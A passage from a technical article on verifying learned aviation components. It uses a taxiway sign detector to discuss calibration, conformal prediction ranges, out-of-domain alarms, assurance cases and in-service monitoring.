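where $I$ runs over all intervals of scores. In the last example the error is 0.19, which exposes the problem. The measure suits systems that act when a score crosses a threshold. If the cutoff error is small, no adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order could improve the decisions by more than twice that error.

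The measure is testable in principle, but the proven margin for a sample of $n$ cases is about $22.4/\sqrt n$ at the 95% confidence level. Reducing this margin to 0.02 would take about 1.26 million cases. The cutoff error also averages over all cases, so an error of 0.01 still permits a gap of 0.5 in a range that contains 2% of cases. The cutoff error is also zero in the fog example, because the model gives the same score in fog and in clear air.

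Researchers are still looking for better measures. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) finds that the cutoff error loses some of its advantage if users may respond to the scores in any way, not just by applying a threshold. Halving the statistical uncertainty then takes eight times as many cases instead of four. That paper and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) each propose an alternative measure.

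An applicant might offer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's reported confidence and the outcome. It needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that always reports 0.9 and is right 90% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.09, while one that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time gets 0.21, although both are perfectly calibrated.

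### When conditions change

All these guarantees assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as those in use. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of how large calibration errors can become when this assumption fails. They distorted test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, a network corrected by temperature scaling had a median calibration error of 0.049 across the distorted sets, but the error was at least 0.180 in the worst quarter of them. Averaging the outputs of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks reduced these figures to 0.037 and 0.110.

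Networks of that period were usually overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer ones tend to be underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. Distorting the images lowered the newer networks' calibration error without temperature scaling, because distortion reduces accuracy more than confidence and so offset some of their initial underconfidence.

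Correcting the scores on clear images removes that reserve. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling raised the calibration error under the strongest distortions by 0.034. For a safety-critical component, it may therefore be better to leave scores somewhat too low than to calibrate them closely on clear images. But Hekler and colleagues did not find the same pattern when the networks were retrained on medical images of skin lesions. There, calibration error rose with the error rate, so an applicant can't assume that a modern network will be cautious on a new task.

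Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Ensembles and models that started from large pretrained networks were the best calibrated. For single models, including some unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the calibration correction improved calibration under these changes but often worsened it in the original conditions. An applicant could therefore improve calibration in fog while worsening it in clear air, and a single average would not reveal this.

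Two studies find the same weakness in other applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines models that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one group of models had a calibration error of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce it (0.403). In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the calibration error of DETR, a detector for road scenes, rose from 0.438 in clear weather to 0.579 at night. Detectors from the YOLO family kept a low error throughout, so calibration depends heavily on the type of network.

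Calibration figures for object detectors need particular care because a detector that outputs only boxes around the objects it finds gives no score to an object it misses. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues showed that common procedures measure calibration and accuracy on different sets of detections. They also improved a detector's calibration in fog, which can make poor performance easier to recognize but did not stop fog from making the detector worse at locating objects.

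The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that miscalibration can vary with an object's class, size and position. For the sign detector, scores for distant signs, which matter most for stopping in time, may be less reliable than scores for near ones. According to the survey, correcting the scores for new conditions is also difficult without labelled examples from those conditions.

If a team knows exactly how the mix of conditions differs between test and service, it can reweight the test cases to match service. Gupta and colleagues prove that this restores a calibration guarantee, as long as the probability of each correct answer for a given input stays the same. But the guaranteed margin of error grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If fog makes up 5% of the test and 20% of service, the squared ratio is about 23, and it is simpler to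 test fog separately.

### A criterion that can be checked

For the sign detector, suppose the component attaches a score to each sign it confirms. The criterion could then read:

> The component shall report each score as the lower edge of its band: 0.80, 0.90 or 0.98. It shall mark a confirmation with a score below 0.80 as unreliable. For each band in each condition listed in Annex A, the share of confirmed signs that are real shall be at least the reported value, at the 95% confidence level by the exact binomial bound. A band with fewer confirmations than the table requires does not pass.

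Annex A might list clear daylight, rain, fog and low sun, each with measurable limits. The bands and minimum counts below are illustrative.

| Original score | Reported score | Minimum confirmations in each condition | Wrong confirmations permitted at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to below 0.90 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 178 |
| 0.90 to below 0.98 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 84 |
| 0.98 to 1 | 0.98 | 2,000 | 29 |

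Reporting only the lower edge leaves three numbers to check instead of a continuous scale, so the result doesn't depend on how smoothly accuracy changes with the score. It also gives a calibrated model some room to pass, because the scores in a band are on average higher than its lower edge. The bound is one-sided because overconfident scores are the dangerous ones. An underconfident detector passes, but the crew may stop paying attention to it if it marks too many real signs as unreliable, so the criterion should also limit how often it does this.

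The model that always reports 0.9 would fail because about 480 of 1,000 confirmations in fog would be wrong, and the table permits 84. In clear air, where it is right 92% of the time, it would have about a 70% chance of passing.

Every band must pass in every condition, so a component with even one overconfident band in one condition has at most a 5% chance of approval, without any correction for the number of checks. But a good component also has more chances to fail. If its confirmations are right 85%, 94% and 99% of the time in the three bands, it passes all 12 checks about 89% of the time.

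Signs must also appear in the test as often as they do in real taxiing. Suppose a detector confirms 90% of real signs and wrongly confirms a sign on 1% of stretches without one. If half the recorded stretches contain a sign, 99% of its confirmations are right. If only one in 50 does, 65% are right. The team should therefore record complete taxi runs and count every confirmation on them. To keep the cases nearly independent, it should count each sign once per run and include many different signs.

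Four conditions require at least 16,000 confirmations, and usually far more, because scores don't spread evenly across the bands. If only 5% of confirmations in fog score between 0.80 and 0.90, the team needs about 20,000 in fog to fill that band. The team could instead merge the two lower bands before the test and report 0.80 for both. It could also add a band for scores above 0.9999, but would then need about 30,000 error-free confirmations in that band for each condition.

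The team must fix the bands and any temperature scaling before the test, and needs new recordings if it changes either afterwards. An assessor still has to judge whether the list of conditions is complete and whether the reported values are high enough for the systems that use them.

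## Verifying uncertainty ranges and out-of-domain alarms

A learned component can report uncertainty in ways other than a confidence score. Suppose the sign detector also estimates the distance to each sign, so that the controller can check whether the aircraft still has room to stop. The detector might report the distance as a range, such as 76 to 84 metres. It might also assign high uncertainty to a sign unlike any in its training data, or raise an alarm because the weather is outside the operational domain.

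These reports involve three separate claims: that the ranges contain the true distance as often as stated, that the reported uncertainty reflects a lack of knowledge, and that the alarm sounds when the input lies outside the domain. A team can verify the ranges, at least on average, but can't directly test whether the uncertainty reflects a lack of knowledge. A test of the alarm covers only the out-of-domain conditions that were tried.

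### Building a range with known coverage

Split conformal prediction turns the estimates of almost any model into ranges with a guaranteed coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain the method and prove its guarantees. For 90% coverage of the distance to a sign, a team would take four steps:

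1. Train the model on one set of data.
2. Run it on a separate calibration set, such as 1,000 approaches to signs at known distances, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick the 901st.
4. In service, report the model's estimate plus or minus that error.

With $n$ calibration cases and a target of $1-\alpha$, the rank to pick is $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 901st error is 4.2 metres and the model estimates 68 metres, the range runs from 63.8 to 72.2 metres. The aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop at full taxiing speed, so the controller can't assume there is enough room.

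The method works because, if the new approach comes from the same source as the calibration approaches, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined order. The range contains the true distance if the error takes one of the first 901 places, which happens with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This holds whether the network is good or bad and whatever distribution the errors follow. But the new case must be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. This condition fails, for example, if a team calibrates in dry weather and operates in rain.

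When the output is a category, the method produces a set of answers instead of a range. For each calibration image, the team calculates how badly the right answer fitted, for instance as one minus the network's score for that answer. It then sorts these values and uses the one at the same rank as before as the threshold. In service, the component reports every answer whose value is at or below the threshold, such as "no-entry sign or holding-position sign".

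A criterion for uncertainty ranges has to limit their width as well as require high coverage, because a poor model gets the same coverage guarantee as a good one but with much wider ranges. Without using the camera at all, a component could even report "any distance" nine times out of ten and an empty range otherwise, and still have exactly 90% coverage.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, but the certified component uses only one of them. If the calibration cases are independent and no two errors are equal, the actual coverage $C$ follows a beta distribution:

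$$C\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k)$$

The coverage of conformal prediction ranges varies from one calibration set to another. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the distribution of this coverage to Vladimir Vovk (2012). With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and one in 20 gives coverage below 88.4%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a team gets an unfavourable calibration set.

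A larger calibration set reduces the spread. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the inverse of the beta distribution to calculate the size needed for a chosen confidence level. By that calculation, about 2,500 cases give 95% confidence that actual coverage is above 89%. Alternatively, the team can keep its 1,000 cases and pick a larger error, the 916th instead of the 901st, to be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90%. This result comes from the same binomial bound as the limits in the calibration criterion.

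An assessor may prefer to check coverage on fresh test data. The result then depends on chance in both the calibration set and the test set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of the observed coverage. With 1,000 cases in each set, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so a criterion requiring 90% observed coverage would fail a range correctly built for 90% almost half the time. Requiring the range to contain the true value in at least 916 of the 1,000 test cases gives the assessor 95% confidence that true coverage is at least 90%, but a range built for exactly 90% would pass only about 12% of the time. A range built for 93% would pass about 90% of the time.

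Very high coverage targets need far more data. For 99.99% coverage, the rank given by the formula exists only with at least 9,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the only range that keeps the guarantee is infinitely wide. With exactly 9,999, the largest error determines the width, so a single wrong reference distance could make every range uselessly wide. Even then, there is a 37% chance that actual coverage is below 99.99%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 cases, as many as it takes to check a confidence score of 0.9999.

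Teams that want to avoid setting data aside can use full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both training and calibration and has the same average guarantee. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example with a 90% target in which roughly one data set in ten leads to ranges that never contain the truth. The example is contrived, and methods in practical use may behave much better. An applicant would still need a further argument, such as evidence that the training algorithm is stable, whereas split conformal prediction needs only independent cases.

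### Coverage in each condition

If 2% of approaches happen in low sun, the ranges could miss the true distance on all of them and still have 90% coverage overall, as long as coverage is about 92% on the rest. Calibrated scores have the same weakness. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes average coverage from conditional coverage, which has to hold for each input, and calls it essential to measure how close a method comes to conditional coverage.

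No useful method can guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. Vovk proved a result of this kind in 2012, as did Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof.

For any image and any distance, say 500 metres, there could be a second world that is the same as ours, except that once in a trillion approaches this exact image appears and the sign is 500 metres away. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every image in every possible world must, in that second world, include 500 metres in its range for the image at least 90% of the time. But a data set collected there would almost certainly contain no such case, so the data can't be used to distinguish the two worlds. The method must therefore include 500 metres in our world too. The same argument applies to every other distance, so the range has to be infinitely wide at least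 90% of the time.

A more modest aim would be 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of approaches. A crude way to achieve this is to build ranges with 99.8% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of it. In 2021, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee has to hold for every possible group and every distribution.

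The practical remedy is to choose a limited number of groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. For example, 90% of errors might fall within 3.5 metres in clear air and 11 metres in fog, so the component would report a wider range in fog. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives the stated coverage in every group. However, each group needs enough calibration cases, and five weather conditions and four distance bands already make 20 groups. With 200 calibration approaches in fog, actual coverage in fog has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The guarantee within each group is also only an average, so higher coverage in thin fog can offset lower coverage in thick fog.

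If the component outputs sets of answers, the team can also calibrate separately for each true answer. This prevents the component from reaching its overall target by always answering "no sign" when signs are rare.

A criterion for the distance ranges could then read:

> In each condition listed in Annex A, the reported range shall contain the surveyed distance on at least 916 of 1,000 independent test approaches. No range shall extend more than 8 metres on either side of the estimate.

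The width limit is only an example, and a real project should derive its own from the stopping distance. If the team can meet the limit in clear air but not in fog, the component isn't accurate enough for fog.

### Noise and ignorance

A wide range doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or wrong labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, either because the training data don't adequately cover the operational domain or because the domain is incompletely defined. More data of the right kind can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but some aleatory uncertainty will always remain. For the sign detector, grain in a night-time image would cause aleatory uncertainty, and a sign design missing from the training data would cause epistemic uncertainty.

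EASA wants applicants to list every source of uncertainty and classify it as aleatory or epistemic. They should minimise aleatory uncertainty as far as practical, assess its effects on the whole system, and allow for it conservatively in any calculation. For epistemic uncertainty, EASA relies on its learning assurance objectives, which cover the model's data, training and generalisation. An assessor would therefore check whether the training images include the sign designs in the domain, and would not have to judge a number meant to measure the model's epistemic uncertainty.

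This is sensible, because EASA can ask for evidence that the gaps are small without asking anyone to measure them image by image. But EASA also asks, in objective EXP-04, for an indication of the level of confidence in the component's output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". An applicant could offer an image-by-image epistemic estimate for this purpose, and Issue 02 has no acceptance test for one.

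Errors can also be hard to classify consistently as aleatory or epistemic. Cima and colleagues count systematic errors that better training data can't remove as aleatory. A page later, they associate errors in regions where the task is "intrinsically harder" with epistemic uncertainty. An error on a distant sign that fills only a few pixels could fit either description, and a better camera would change the classification again. Two competent assessors could agree on all the facts and still classify the error differently.

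### Why ignorance has no ground truth

A team can check a confidence score against outcomes, because every image either contains a sign or doesn't. Epistemic uncertainty depends on how the model relates to its training data, so the team can't find its correct value by surveying the airport.

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.6 to each image in two groups. In one group, spray hides half of each sign. In the other, the signs are clearly visible but have an unfamiliar design. If the detector is right on 60% of the images in each group, its scores are calibrated in both. If it also splits its uncertainty into aleatory and epistemic parts, any split is compatible with the same outcomes, so counting correct answers can't show which split is right.

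Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ. The estimate depends on how many networks they train and how different they make them. Cima and colleagues consider it likely that different models will behave differently on unfamiliar data, but this is not guaranteed. If none of the training images show snow, for example, all the networks may make the same mistake on a snow-covered sign, and the estimate will be low when it should be high.

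A team can test whether an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is useful. It could leave all snow images out of training, check that the estimate is higher on them than on familiar images, then add some to the training data and check that the estimate falls on the remaining snow images. It could also check that the component makes more mistakes where the estimate is high. Assessors can agree on the results of these tests. But passing them shows only that the estimate responds to missing snow images. It doesn't establish that a value of 0.3 means three times as much uncertainty as 0.1, or that the estimate would respond to smoke.

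### Validating the estimates

Cima and colleagues mainly advise stating what the probability refers to. A 90% range of 76 to 84 metres either contains the true distance to a particular sign or it doesn't. The 90% is how often the method's ranges contain the true distance over many approaches, so the claim is incomplete until the applicant specifies which approaches.

The uncertainty of a physical measurement is usually estimated by repeating it, but rerunning a static network on the same image gives the same output. Cima and colleagues suggest treating successive video images as repeated measurements, adding a little noise to the input, or comparing several networks. All three can reveal an unstable output, but a stable output can still be wrong. One of Daedalean's networks misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images showed a helicopter whose rotor sits on a triangular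 mount, which looks rather like a cone. A network that makes this error may well repeat it in every image of the video.

A network can also learn to predict its own uncertainty as an additional output. Cima and colleagues think this makes sense only for inputs from the training distribution, so an applicant can't use it alone as evidence that the network recognises unfamiliar inputs. For numerical outputs, a common technique is to train the network to predict the limits of a range directly. The proof that these limits are correct assumes perfect training, which real projects don't achieve, so the team has to check the limits experimentally. Split conformal prediction can correct them if the calibration data resemble the data the network receives in service.

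### What an alarm test can support

EASA distinguishes the domain of the learned component from that of the wider system, and expects applicants to ensure that the system detects inputs outside either one. If an input is outside the component's domain, other functions should maintain the intended behaviour. If it is outside the system's domain, the intended function is no longer available, and alerts and procedures should keep the operation safe. In heavy snow, for example, the aircraft could switch off the sign alert and inform the crew.

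Checking the limits is easy for a few measured quantities. For example, a rain gauge can show whether rainfall exceeds 10 millimetres per hour. Checking images is much harder because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and the images a camera could really record occupy a small, irregular part of the space of possible pixel values. Cima and colleagues therefore describe methods that first reduce an image to fewer numbers. Some use simple measures, such as brightness and contrast. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. If the autoencoder has learned from ordinary taxiway images, a poor reconstruction suggests that the new image is unusual.

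If the compressed data don't match the domain, the original images don't either. But the compressed data can match even when the original images don't, because compression may have removed the unusual part. Correcting an image can also hide a problem. Software can brighten a dark image until its average brightness is normal, but it can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

Cima and colleagues stress that these methods provide statistical evidence, not definite answers. An alarm can sound for an input inside the domain or fail to sound for one outside it. They want applicants to analyse both errors and, in particular, to quantify the remaining probability that out-of-domain data go undetected.

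The false alarm rate is the easier of the two to verify. A team can measure how unusual each of 999 images from the domain looks, for instance by its reconstruction error, and set the alarm to sound only if at most nine of them look at least as unusual as the new image. On average, at most 1% of new images from the domain will then trigger the alarm, by the same argument about ranks that applies to uncertainty ranges.

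There is no equivalent guarantee for missed alarms, because nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the domain. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of snow-covered signs, 90% of signs in smoke and 20% of signs with an unfamiliar design. If 90% of the test images show snow and the rest are split evenly between the other two conditions, the detection rate is 94.6%. With equal shares of all three, it is 69.7%. Neither figure applies to an untested condition such as a cracked lens. Whether an alarm meets a criterion such as "the alarm shall detect 95% of out-of-domain inputs" therefore depends on who chooses the test images.

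Public benchmarks have the same problem. OpenOOD compares many detection methods on image collections and reports separate results for "near" collections, whose objects resemble those in the training data, and "far" ones, such as pictures of textures. Methods generally do worse on the near collections. An applicant could test the sign alarm on photographs of textures and report an excellent detection rate, even if the alarm often missed unfamiliar airport signs.

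Even a perfect out-of-domain alarm would not prevent every missed sign, because the detector may miss a faded sign in ordinary daylight, which is inside the domain. The detector may also work well in rain of 10.1 millimetres per hour, which is outside the domain. Safety depends on whether the component relies on a wrong output, and this has a ground truth.

### Judging the outputs that the component accepts

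A criterion can avoid the problem of classifying inputs by limiting what the component does with them. On each approach, the component either accepts the task or rejects it and notifies the crew that the sign alert is unavailable. The criterion limits the miss rate among accepted approaches and the share of approaches rejected. The assessor doesn't have to establish what the underlying numbers mean, whether the decision to reject depends on a confidence score, an epistemic estimate, an autoencoder or a rain gauge.

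Both limits are necessary because a component that rejects everything never makes an undetected mistake but is useless. Cima and colleagues object similarly to designs that rely on a safety monitor, since even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that the aircraft detects failures, not that the function works. They also doubt that a safe fallback always exists. A taxiing aircraft can brake, for example, but stopping on a runway is unsafe. The sign alert relies on an attentive crew as its fallback.

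For the sign detector, the criterion could read:

> The test shall use recordings of complete taxi runs, with no approach removed because of weather or light. On the approaches it accepts, the component shall miss fewer than 2 signs per 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. It shall reject at most 5% of all approaches and at most 20% of those in any condition listed in Annex A. A rejection counts only if the crew receives it at least 67 metres before the sign.

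The next table shows invented results for 25,000 independent approaches and three possible settings of the rejection threshold.

| Setting | Approaches rejected | Signs missed on accepted approaches | Upper bound on misses per 10,000 accepted | Result against the overall limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 0 | 9 | 6.3 | Fails on misses |
| Moderate | 500 (2%) | 1 | 1.9 | Passes |
| Strict | 3,000 (12%) | 0 | 1.4 | Fails on rejections |

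The team has to choose the setting on other recordings before the test.

The moderate setting could still violate the limit for individual conditions. Low sun makes up 2% of approaches, or 500 of the 25,000, so the component might have rejected every approach in low sun and no others.

Rejections can add more risk for the aircraft as a whole than misses do. Suppose pilots overlook one sign in 100, independently of the component. If the component rejects 2% of approaches, about 2 signs in 10,000 get no alert and are also overlooked by the pilots. If it also misses 2 in 10,000 of the signs it accepts, that adds only about 2 in a million. The rejection warning may make pilots look more carefully, but they would have to overlook only about one sign in 10,000 after a warning for the two figures to be equal. The limit on rejections therefore needs to be justified as carefully as the limit on misses.

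Because the recordings include whatever the aircraft met, the result also covers rare conditions that nobody listed. If an unusual haze occurs on one approach in 100,000 and the component silently misses the sign every time, this adds only 0.1 misses per 10,000. If a failure of the function would be catastrophic and the limit were 2 in 10 billion, the same haze would cause misses at 50,000 times the limit. Yet 25,000 recordings would probably not contain any examples of it.

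The result no longer holds if operations change, for instance if the airline adds an airport with heavy snow or unfamiliar signs. A supplementary test can cover changes that the applicant foresees. For each condition on a separate list, such as snow-covered signs, the laboratory could record 300 independent approaches. To pass, the component would have to either confirm the sign in time or reject the approach in all 300. A pass supports a success rate of at least 99% in that condition, with 95% confidence. The test provides no figure for unlisted conditions, which might include smoke.

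## Deciding on approval and checking it in service

Even if the sign detector meets every criterion in its certification plan, an assessor must still decide whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the operational domain includes the conditions that matter, whether the test data resemble real operations, and whether the threshold is right. The tests can't settle these questions because the people who designed them had to assume the answers.

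For example, Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 assumes four-hour flights. The safety objective is per flight hour, so an airline that flies one-hour routes can allow only a quarter of the failure probability on each flight. With two signs per flight, its limit would be 5 in 100,000. A detector could pass the original test and still be too unreliable for this airline, and the test report would not show the problem.

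### Recording the judgements

An assurance case can record each judgement as a claim, together with the evidence for it and the findings that would refute it. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for defeaters and for arguing that a system remains safe as it changes, in a report on autonomous systems that use machine learning. BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example for ISO/PAS 8800 in which the documents from developing a traffic-sign detector become evidence in the detector's assurance argument.

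For the taxiway detector, the four judgements might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence at approval | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Fault tree, interviews with pilots and ground crews | An incident with no matching entry, such as a crew stopping on a runway because of a false alert |
| The domain includes the conditions that matter | Annex A, 12 months of taxi recordings | Regular operation in a condition that Annex A omits, such as temporary illuminated signs |
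| The test data resemble operations | Comparison with the reference recordings | Low sun on 6% of approaches instead of 2% |
| The threshold is right | Derivation from the safety objective | Shorter flights, more signs per flight, or pilots who look out less because they rely on the alert |

The last column makes the judgements easier to challenge. If the applicant can't name a finding that would refute a claim, the assessor can't check that claim later.

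### Putting a number on the judgement

An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the four claims can be at least 80% sure that all of them are true, because the four 5% doubts add up to at most 20%, however the claims are related. The 95% figures are still opinions, though. Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in an argument, usually by scoring each piece of evidence and combining the scores into one for the main safety claim.

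In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques. A journal article with the same title followed in 2017. They reproduced the inventors' own examples where they could and then varied them, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on an unfair choice of weights. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and they considered the third's example unsuitable.

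In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards and the evidence for all of them is good. The technique gives the main safety claim a sufficiency of 0.801 out of 1. If the evidence for one hazard is instead very poor, the sufficiency falls only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the technique. The good evidence about the other hazards masks the problem, although one uncontrolled hazard can be enough to cause an accident. If the analyst then describes 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without any change to the system or the evidence, the sufficiency drops to 0.079.

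Another technique takes confidence in the completeness of the hazard list as an input. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1%, the resulting confidence in the system's safety fell from 90% to 86%. An assessor using the technique could therefore be almost certain that the list was incomplete and still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

There was little evidence for these techniques. One group had compared its technique with the judgements of 31 students, but used the same data to calibrate the technique and to assess it. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown that typical analysts get trustworthy results from these techniques, though they don't claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong. They suggest testing whether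 different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

A technique that fails on a counterexample might still work well in most cases. But an approval criterion such as "confidence in the safety case shall be at least 0.8" would be poor, because an applicant could meet it by dividing the hazards differently.

### Uncertainty-aware evaluation

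A narrower use of these ideas is to calculate how far to trust a particular measurement. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, ask how metrics for a learned function relate to its safety requirements, and how much confidence the results justify. They use Subjective Logic, which expresses an opinion about a claim as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, these are usually

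$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The uncertainty $u$ starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The estimated success rate is $b+au$, where $a$ is the rate assumed before any evidence, often 0.5. Burton and colleagues then combine opinions about the function with opinions about the evidence.

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) estimate the recall (one minus the miss rate) of a network that classifies German traffic signs. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the sample size alone gives a cautious estimate of 95.6%. They then discount this for imperfect calibration, using the Brier score, which lowers it to 94%. If the test data cover only 99% of the combinations of conditions in the domain, the estimate falls to 91%, and at 90% coverage to 70%.

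The published figures contain two errors. The interval behind the 95.6% is labelled 95% but matches a 99% interval, and the uncertainty about calibration should be about 0.004 instead of 0.0002. Correcting both still gives a final estimate of about 94%. The discount for calibration is harder to defend. If poor confidence scores cause the network to miss signs, those misses are already among the ten that the researchers counted, so the method penalises them twice. The discount for coverage addresses a real gap, but its size comes from the combination rule rather than from measurements of how the network performs in the missing conditions. Herd and Burton call for empirical work to check how well the resulting distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

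### CUBICS

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use the same logic to estimate performance separately for each situation, and to keep updating the estimates from data collected in use. The method needs a list of conditions, such as weather and time of day, an estimate of how often each occurs, and a record of successes and failures. It has four steps:

1. Divide the operational domain into situations, such as "rain, at night".
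2. Form an opinion about the component's reliability in each situation.
3. Update the opinions with each new observation. If the system is 80% sure that it is raining, a missed object counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.
4. Weight the situations by how often they occur to get an overall estimate.

In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true rates over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector, on a large set of labelled driving images. The table shows some of the results for detecting people.

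| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show the poor result in fog. Weighting the situations gives the same overall recall of 65.3%, but with 21 times as much uncertainty, because it also includes the uncertainty from situations with little data and from estimating how often each one occurs. Based on the table, an engineer could restrict operation in fog or collect more foggy images.

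For strict safety limits, however, the assumed starting rate matters a great deal. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method estimates a recall of 33% for that situation, but would estimate 60% with a starting rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5. For the sign detector, the estimated miss rate would drop below 2 in 10,000 after about 5,000 approaches without a miss, but 95% confidence requires 15,000. A criterion based on this method should therefore use a confidence bound instead of the estimate.

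The method also depends on sorting observations into the right situations. Herd and colleagues' formulas suggest that sorting errors can lead to overconfidence, although their paper concludes that they don't and that they mainly blur the differences between situations. If 1% of the clear daytime observations were sorted into "fog, dawn or dusk", the estimated recall there would double to about 51%, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

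Herd and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The number of situations grows very quickly as conditions are added, the method leaves out conditions that nobody listed, and failures may cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. Old observations count as much as new ones, so the estimate can lag behind a change in performance. They designed the method for data from the field, but their experiment used images that people had already labelled.

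### From approval to monitoring

Under UL 4600, a safety argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). Evidence that was valid at approval can become invalid when an airline adds routes or an airport replaces its signs.

EASA wants applicants to prepare for this before approval. They identify the data that must be recorded for a continuous safety assessment (Objective SA-02 of EASA's Concept Paper). They also define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold (Objective SA-03). For the sign detector, the recorded data might include the aircraft's position, the images from each approach, the network's outputs, any alert or rejection, and the software version.

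The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 serve a similar purpose. Each one links a metric and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if there has been no accident. A plan for the sign detector could contain these entries, with illustrative numbers:

| Assumption | Target | Threshold | Evaluation period | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
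| The component rarely misses a sign | Fewer than 2 misses per 10,000 approaches | 19 misses | 62,000 approaches | Restrict or withdraw the alert |
| Low sun is rare | 2% of approaches | 4% | 3 months | Recalculate the miss rate with the new share |
| Flights pass few signs | 2 per flight | 3 per flight | 3 months | Derive a new limit per sign |
| The alert is usually available | At most 5% of approaches rejected | 7% | 1 month | Find the cause and reassess the risk to crews |

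The plan should also state who acts and how quickly. Restricting the function makes sense if the misses share a condition that the crew or the aircraft can recognise, such as low sun or a particular airport. Otherwise, the airline should withdraw the function until somebody finds the cause. To restore it, the applicant should have to meet the original criteria again in the affected conditions.

The sign alert is fairly easy to withdraw because pilots can taxi without it. If an aircraft couldn't operate without a component, withdrawing that component would ground the fleet, so the plan should set the threshold and the response before approval.

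### Noticing that the failure rate has doubled

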